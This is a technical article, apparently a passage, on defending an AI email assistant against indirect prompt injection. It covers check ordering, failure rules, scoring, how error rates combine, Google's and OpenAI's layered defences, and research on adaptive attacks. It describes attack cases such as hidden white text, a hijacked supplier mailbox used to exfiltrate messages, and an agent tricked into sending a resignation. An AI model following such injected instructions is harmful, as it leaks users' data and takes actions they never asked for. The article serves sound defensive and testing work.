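The page may also have changed since the crawler visited, or its server may show different content to different visitors. Paul's site displayed its instructions only to programs that identified themselves as Claude. A crawler with another name would have recorded the same addresses without receiving the instructions.

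Addresses from the user are no safer in this respect. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* describes a test in which Rehberger asked Anthropic's coding agent to summarise a web page, and in up to 80% of attempts the agent ran an attacker's code. The page would have passed a provenance check because the user had asked for it. Anthropic told Rehberger that the agent was working as designed.

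## Building the pipeline and testing it

None of these checks covers the whole attack. Exact-URL provenance can stop private data from leaving in an address, but it lets hostile pages in. A text filter may recognise some of them, but it has no effect on a request the model has already written. A pipeline therefore runs several checks in a fixed order, before and after the model reads each item, and needs a rule for what happens when a check breaks down.

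### The order of the checks

Most of the order follows from what each check needs as input. The language identifier needs clean text, the guard model needs a language label, and a reputation lookup needs a parsed host. When the order is otherwise free, quick checks go first so that the guard model doesn't run on mail that a simple rule would have stopped. Checks on requests come later because the requests don't exist until the model has read the email.

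The software can pass an item on unchanged, strip part of it, label it for later checks, restrict the assistant's tools, ask the user, quarantine the item or block a request. The model can't read a quarantined item until a person releases it.

| Stage | Input | Possible results | Action | If the check itself fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sender authentication | Results from the company's mail server | Pass, fail, no record | Label; restrict tools unless the result is a pass | Treat the sender as unauthenticated |
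| 2. Cleaning | Raw email or page | Clean, hidden text, ambiguous characters | Pass, strip or label | Quarantine |
| 3. Language identification | Cleaned segments | Tested language, untested language, undetermined | Label; restrict tools for the last two | Treat as undetermined |
| 4. Known phrases and guard model | Cleaned segments with their labels; removed text | Safe, suspicious, known attack | Pass, restrict tools or quarantine | Restrict tools |
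| 5. Tool-call check | Function, inputs and origin labels | Permitted, consequential, forbidden | Pass, ask or block | Block |
| 6. URL origin and host | Complete URL | Known URL on an approved host, known URL on a new host, URL that the model composed | Pass, ask or block | Block |
| 7. Reputation | Parsed URL | No record of abuse, new domain, listed as dangerous | Pass, ask or block | Leave the link unopened |
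| 8. Fetching | Checked URL | Page, redirect, internal address | Send a page to stage 2 and a redirect to stage 6; block an internal address | Stop and tell the user that the page did not load |
| 9. Reply check | Text for display | Plain text, link, external image | Pass or strip | Show plain text only |

Stage 6 comes before any outside lookup because a lookup can leak data. The software should also finish the automatic checks before it asks the user anything. Otherwise the office manager might approve a link that the software then rejects because it is on the blocklist.

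Checks fail when a service is down, a file is malformed or time runs out, and an attacker can cause some of these failures. For example, a very long email might make the guard model exceed its time limit. If the software then treated the email as safe, the attacker would have bypassed the guard just by slowing it down. A failed check should therefore never allow the assistant to do more than a doubtful result would.

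Quarantining every email during a failure would be safe, but one broken service could then stop all the office's mail. For most incoming checks, restricting tools is a better compromise, because the office manager still gets a summary. Cleaning is an exception, because without it nobody knows what text the model would receive. For outgoing requests, blocking is best, because the assistant can retry a blocked request later, but nobody can recall data once it has left.

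### Hard rules and scores

Under a hard rule, the software blocks any request to an internal address or to a URL that the model composed, regardless of anything else about the email. Other signals are too weak to justify blocking a request on their own and should only add to a score. The point values in this table are invented.

| Signal | Points |
|---|---|
| First email from this authenticated address | 1 |
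| Linked domain less than 30 days old | 2 |
| Link text that shows a different domain | 2 |
| Language unusual for this office | 1 |

At three points, the assistant needs approval to open links or send messages.

Mixing hard rules with the score would be dangerous. If an internal address added five points and ten years of correspondence with a supplier subtracted five, an attacker who had taken over the supplier's mailbox could make the assistant open an internal page. Familiarity should never cancel a hard rule. Missing information shouldn't lower the score either, so if the software can't find a domain's registration date, it should treat the domain as new.

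### Two attacks on the office manager

In the first attack, someone forges the supplier's address and copies a published injection into the email in white type. In the second, the attacker has taken over the supplier's mailbox and sends an email linking to an invoice on docs.example, a document service the supplier has used for years. The invoice contains a visible instruction, written as an ordinary office procedure, to file recent messages through a form on the same service.

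| Stage | Forged email | Email from the hijacked account |
|---|---|---|
| Sender authentication | DMARC fails, so links need approval | Pass |
| Cleaning | Removes the white sentence | Finds nothing to remove |
| Language identification | English | English |
| Known phrases and guard model | Finds a known injection in the removed text; quarantines the email | Safe |
| Tool-call check | Not reached | Permits opening the invoice |
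| URL origin and host | Not reached | The link came from the email, and the host is approved |
| Reputation | Not reached | No record of abuse |
| Fetching | Not reached | The invoice loads and passes stages 2 to 4 |
| Tool-call check, second request | Not reached | Permits opening another page |
| URL origin and host, second request | Not reached | The model composed the address, so the software blocks it |
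| Reply check | Not reached | No links or images; the summary appears with a warning |

The model never reads the forged email. If the phrase filter had missed the injection, the cleaner would still have kept it from the model. If the cleaner had missed it too, any link would have needed approval because the email failed its DMARC check.

The second attack passes every input check, and the sender's history and the domain's reputation make it look more trustworthy. Only the exact-URL check stops the request. A host allowlist alone would have permitted the leak, since docs.example is on it.

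After such a block, the software should end the task instead of returning an error to the model, because a model still following the paragraph might try to send the text another way, such as in pieces. The software should also quarantine the email and search for other staff who received it. The summary may still contain a false account number.

### A harmless quote in Polish

A small Polish printing company emails the office for the first time. The email passes DMARC and links to a price quote on the company's new website, whose domain is 12 days old. The guard works well in Polish, so the language label alone doesn't restrict the assistant. But the email scores one point for a new sender, two for a new domain and one for an unusual language. Because the total is four, the assistant can summarise the email but can't open the quote without approval.

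If the email arrives at 5 p.m. and the office manager approves the link at 9 a.m. the next morning, she sees the printer's prices 16 hours later than those of a competitor she already knows. If 150 legitimate emails a month need approval and each takes 20 seconds, she spends 50 minutes a month on them. If she overlooks a printer's request, that printer loses the order.

A patient attacker scores lower than the printer. He gets only one point if he registered his domain two months ago, writes in English and uses a plainly written link, because the score measures unfamiliarity more than danger.

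The company can make the scoring fairer. The sender and the domain are both new because the business is new, so the software could count only the larger of the two scores. It could also drop the point for Polish, since the routing rules already deal with languages. The printer would then score two points, and the assistant could open the quote. These changes would also let in more new malicious domains, which the blocklist and the outgoing checks would have to stop. Once the office manager has approved the printer, the software should save the address and the host so that the next quote isn't delayed.

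### How error rates combine

Suppose three checks miss 30%, 40% and 50% of attacks. If their errors are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.06, or 6%.

If the checks fail on the same attacks, the share of attacks missed could be as high as 30%, the miss rate of the best check alone, in which case the other two would add nothing.

False alarms add up as well. With false-positive rates of 1%, 1% and 2%, the share of harmless emails that at least one check flags is

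1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98) ≈ 0.04, or 4%,

if the errors are independent. If all the false alarms fall on the same emails, the share is 2%.

Errors are rarely independent, because some attacks are harder for every check to catch. The next table uses invented rates and assumes that half the attacks are copied from published examples, half are reworded, and the checks fail independently within each half.

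| Attacks | First check misses | Second check misses | Third check misses | All three miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 10% | 20% | 30% | 0.6% |
| Reworded | 50% | 60% | 70% | 21% |
| Average | 30% | 40% | 50% | 10.8% |

The averages are the same as before, but nearly 11% of the attacks get through instead of 6%. If every attacker rewords, 21% do.

The software could restrict tools when one check flags an email and quarantine the email when at least two do. If the checks' errors were independent, at least two of the three would flag 65% of attacks but only about 0.05% of harmless emails. In the earlier example of 100 malicious emails among 100,000, that means catching 65 attacks and flagging about 50 harmless emails. Acting on any single flag would catch 94 attacks but also affect almost 4,000 harmless emails.

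Combining checks helps most when they test different facts. Three text filters that read the same paragraph may all miss a polite request, while a text filter, a sender check and a host allowlist are less likely to fail together.

### The layers around Gemini

Google has published several accounts of how it combines checks in its own products. The June 2025 account lists five layers of defence around a Gemini model that Google had also trained to resist injections. In April 2026, Gavish described how Google updates these defences. *Defend against agentic risks with multi-layered protections in Google Workspace Studio* (Quinney, 2026) describes further controls for automated sequences of office tasks, which Google calls flows.

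| Layer | Fixed rule or model? | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Training on attacks | Model | Gemini ignores more injected instructions |
| Content classifiers | Model | Remove hostile emails and files, or block the whole answer |
| Security reminders around the content | Text that the model has to obey | Keep Gemini on the user's task |
| Removal of external images | Fixed rule | Prevents automatic image requests |
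| Safe Browsing check | List lookup | Removes listed links from answers |
| User confirmation | Fixed rule | Holds risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event |
| Rules on sequences of tools | Fixed rule | Prevent forbidden combinations |
| Limited permissions in Studio | Fixed rule | A flow that only sends email can't open files in Google Drive |
| Data-loss rules in Studio | Fixed rule | Keep Gemini out of files with certain labels |

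The fifth layer in the 2025 account is a notice telling users when a defence has stopped an attack. Studio also has a classifier that compares a flow's instructions, context and output, and stops the flow if hostile content appears to have diverted it.

Google measures a new defence by running the same simulated attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with and without it. Gavish gives no figures from these tests, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes. The accounts also don't cover what happens when a check stops working.

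Nicolas Lidzborski, a Google engineer who works on Gemini's security in Workspace, described a similar order in a March 2026 conference talk. According to *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google* (2026), a set of notes on the talk, his design first removes hidden text and known spam, then marks untrusted content for the model. Ordinary code then determines which actions the assistant may take, and a last step cleans links and images in the reply. One of his example rules forbids all outside requests once the assistant has read Workspace data. That rule would have stopped the attack from the hijacked account before the assistant opened the invoice, but it would also stop the assistant from opening a genuine invoice.

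### The dispute over input filtering

Lidzborski thinks defenders can't win by filtering, and a summary of the talk, *Securing Workspace GenAI at Google Speed* (2026), calls filtering "fundamentally futile". Fixed lists miss encoded text that a model can still read. Trained classifiers miss synonyms and translations into languages with little training data. A language model used as a judge can itself be swayed by a sentence stating that the content is safe.

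An experiment by the security company Swept AI appears to support him. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a chatbot's standing instructions and had an attacking model try to extract them, ten times per round. Text patterns combined with a classifier on the input lasted 39 rounds, and a plain instruction never to reveal the secrets lasted 49. A fixed filter on the output let no secrets through in 15,000 attempts, half of them with other defences also in place.

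The perfect result is weaker than it looks because the test counted a leak only if the answer contained pieces of the instructions, and the filter blocked any answer that did. An encoded secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The attacks also came from the chatbot's user, not from an email or page, and Swept AI has a commercial interest because it sells tests of this kind. The scoring flaw doesn't affect the finding that the input filter failed early.

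In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke every detector they tested, and stacking several did not solve the problem. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks, as one limited part of a defence. The scan of Common Crawl supports this, since a few dozen templates accounted for nearly all the confirmed injections.

Much of the disagreement is about which attacker to expect. A filter helps an office a lot if most of the injections it receives are copied, but helps little if a determined attacker has targeted it. Filters can also disrupt ordinary work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that two trained filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced the share of harmless tasks an agent completed by a quarter to a half, because they also removed content the agent needed. A short list of known templates takes less computing power and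 should remove much less.

Both sides can accept fixed limits on actions. Lidzborski's own design filters known spam first but relies on code to control what the assistant does. *Surviving the Perfect Storm*, the talk's resource page, recommends building each layer on the assumption that attackers will get through the one before it.

### What adaptive attackers did to defences

Google DeepMind tested eight added defences on its Gemini 2.0 model (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). In the tests, a simulated user asked for a summary of a calendar event. The event contained an instruction to copy a passport number from earlier in the conversation into the event's description, where the attacker could read it. The same instruction had to work in conversations the attacker had never seen. Three programs searched for effective wordings,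 and finding a highly successful one against the undefended model cost less than $10.

One of the defences, a perplexity filter, was close to a conventional check. It rejects text to which a language model assigns a low probability, such as a string of random words. Shi and colleagues set it to flag 1% of harmless text, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the three programs wrote normal sentences, which the filter is not designed to reject, and only the third produced random-looking text.

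These first attacks came from searches against the undefended model. When the programs could adapt to each defence, their new attacks worked at least as well as the first ones in 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defence. In the other eight, the first attacks worked better, perhaps because the defence made it hard for a program to detect which changes were helping. A tester should therefore try both kinds.

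Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful attacks. Attacks written for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time on that model but only 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. However, a new search against Gemini 2.5 found a calendar attack that worked 94.6% of the time. Adding a warning not to reveal private information reduced this to 6.2%, but the warning could also make it harder for a user to send her passport number to a travel agent.

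Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In part of the study, people and a search program attacked the same set of cases. The program succeeded in 69% of the cases, and the people together succeeded in all of them.

Ma and colleagues gave their attacker less help, letting it try only six new versions of each injection and telling it only how often each one worked. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model.

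| Defence | Method | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Trained filter | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | Trained filter | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Language model that removes instructions | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on tool calls, with a language model as judge | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Nasr and colleagues got past PIGuard 71% of the time, but their program received the filter's confidence score after each attempt. A success rate means little without the attacker's budget and the information the attacker had.

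Attack success also depended on how specific the user's request was. When the request left the action open, as in "do all the tasks on my list", adaptive attacks succeeded 46% to 54% of the time against all three filters. Against PIGuard, the rate was only 17% when the request named the action and all its details. An injection on a task list can be written as one more task, so it doesn't have to look like an instruction to an AI. Because the three filters shared this weakness, multiplying their error rates would be misleading.

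Systems that limit actions did much better. Attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time, for every type of request, against DRIFT, Progent (which restricts tool calls by policy) and ROPE (which tracks where values come from). CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it caused more harmless tasks to fail than any other defence. This result is less favourable to CaMeL than the summaries of its performance on AgentDojo.

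A newer test supports the same conclusion. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) took injections that had worked on an undefended agent and replayed them once, unchanged, against three of these systems. DRIFT let through 2.6%, Progent 7.7% and ROPE 8.3%. These figures are lower limits because the attacker didn't adapt to the defences. The systems lowered the completion rate for harmless tasks by 18 to 32 percentage points, whereas Ma and colleagues measured a drop of at most 7 points for Progent and ROPE. The two teams used different models, so a company has to measure this drop on its own assistant.

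Recent models resist attacks better even without added defences. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attack programs against Claude Haiku 5.5, and none succeeded in more than 6.2% of the scenarios.

### A test plan

| Test | Method | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless traffic | Run several weeks of real mail through the pipeline | False alarms, delays and unfinished tasks, by language |
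| Known attacks | Replay a catalogue of past attacks many times | Success rate and the stage that stopped each attack |
| Adaptive attackers | Give people and programs a fixed number of attempts | Success by number of attempts and by type of attack |
| Layer removal | Switch off each layer in turn | Change in successful attacks and finished tasks |
| Latency | Measure at the busiest hour | Median delay and the slowest 1% |
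| User overrides | Review approvals and add some requests that users should refuse | Mistaken approvals and refusals |
| Stale lists and failures | Use old lists and disconnect each service | Missed attacks and what the software actually did |

The harmless mail should include newsletters, bilingual notices and first emails from new companies, since these cause many of the false alarms. The user requests should include vague ones such as "deal with my inbox", because a test with only precise requests would make the filters look safer than they are.

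Each known attack should be run many times because models don't always respond the same way. If an attack works one time in ten, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once.

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) provides a useful design for the adaptive part. One attacker uses fixed pages and doesn't know the defence, another gets ten rounds of feedback from the defended agent, and a third reuses pages that worked on a different agent. The third resembles a criminal who refines an email on his own copy of a product before sending it to the victim.

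The attackers should also have to try different types of attack, because a search tends to return to whatever worked first. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker had to use one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, the model held out in only 36% of scenarios, so the general search had evidently not exhausted that technique.

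OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a more powerful tester, a language model that OpenAI trained to attack its browser agent. Before choosing the final version of an injection, the tester tries it in a simulator and reads the agent's reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. In one case, the tester planted an email in a user's inbox, and when the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. A list that permits all colleagues as recipients would not have stopped this message, but requiring approval before sending would have given the user a chance to stop it.

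Removing layers from the pipeline shows what each check contributes. Lan and colleagues tested their defences mainly one at a time, which shows what each can do by itself but not what it adds to the others. When two layers catch the same attacks, removing only one makes no difference, and a tester might wrongly conclude that neither is needed. The tester should also remove such layers together. Adaptive attackers need to try again after each removal, because the attacks they developed against the full pipeline may not exploit the gap.

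The scoring method must not miss the same failures that the defence misses. To check whether a secret leaked, testers can run the receiving server themselves and search its log for the secret in plain text, encoded, or split into pieces.

The average lookup time can hide how often emails are delayed. If processing an email takes 20 lookups and each has an independent 1% chance of lasting more than a second, about 18% of emails will have at least one slow lookup. Engineers might respond by shortening the time limits, but then more checks would fail and the failure rules would apply more often. They should record how often those rules apply.

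Google adjusts its detection thresholds using the override rate, the share of automated decisions that people reject. A high rate can mean that a check raises too many false alarms. A low rate may mean that the check is accurate or that people have stopped reading, and Lidzborski warns that users turn into "approval bots". A few simulated requests that users should refuse can show which explanation is right. The software shouldn't loosen a rule automatically when users override it, because an attacker who persuades enough users to do so would weaken the check for everyone.

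To measure the effect of a stale blocklist, the tester can run this week's known phishing links against last week's list and count the additional misses. Suffix lists, look-alike tables and indexes of public URLs also go out of date. Each needs a maximum age, after which the software treats the check as failed. The tester can then disconnect the services one by one to see whether the failure rules work as written. For example, a fetching library may retry a request without the proxy, which would not appear in a design document.

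### Monitoring after launch

The company should repeat the tests after every change to the model, the guard, the lists or the tools. Between tests, it depends on its logs. For each email, the software should record the origin labels, the result and version of every check, the tool calls the model requested, and any approval. The logs contain private data, so the assistant must not be able to read them, and only a few people should have access.

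A blocked request to a URL that the model composed deserves immediate attention, especially if the assistant has just read an external page. It should be rare in normal use, and it may mean that an attack has passed every earlier check. Repeated failures of one check also deserve an alert, because someone may be causing them.

Staff must also be able to stop the assistant quickly. Quinney explains that Workspace Studio's logs record which flow performed an action and who owns that flow. From a log entry, an administrator can go to a page where they can pause all flows or withdraw a single permission, such as access to Drive.

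Each new attack should then go into the catalogue of known attacks, together with reworded versions. Google does this with attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports. OpenAI trains new versions of its agent on the attacks its automated tester finds, and uses them to improve monitoring and other safeguards. It expects to keep doing this indefinitely because it thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.
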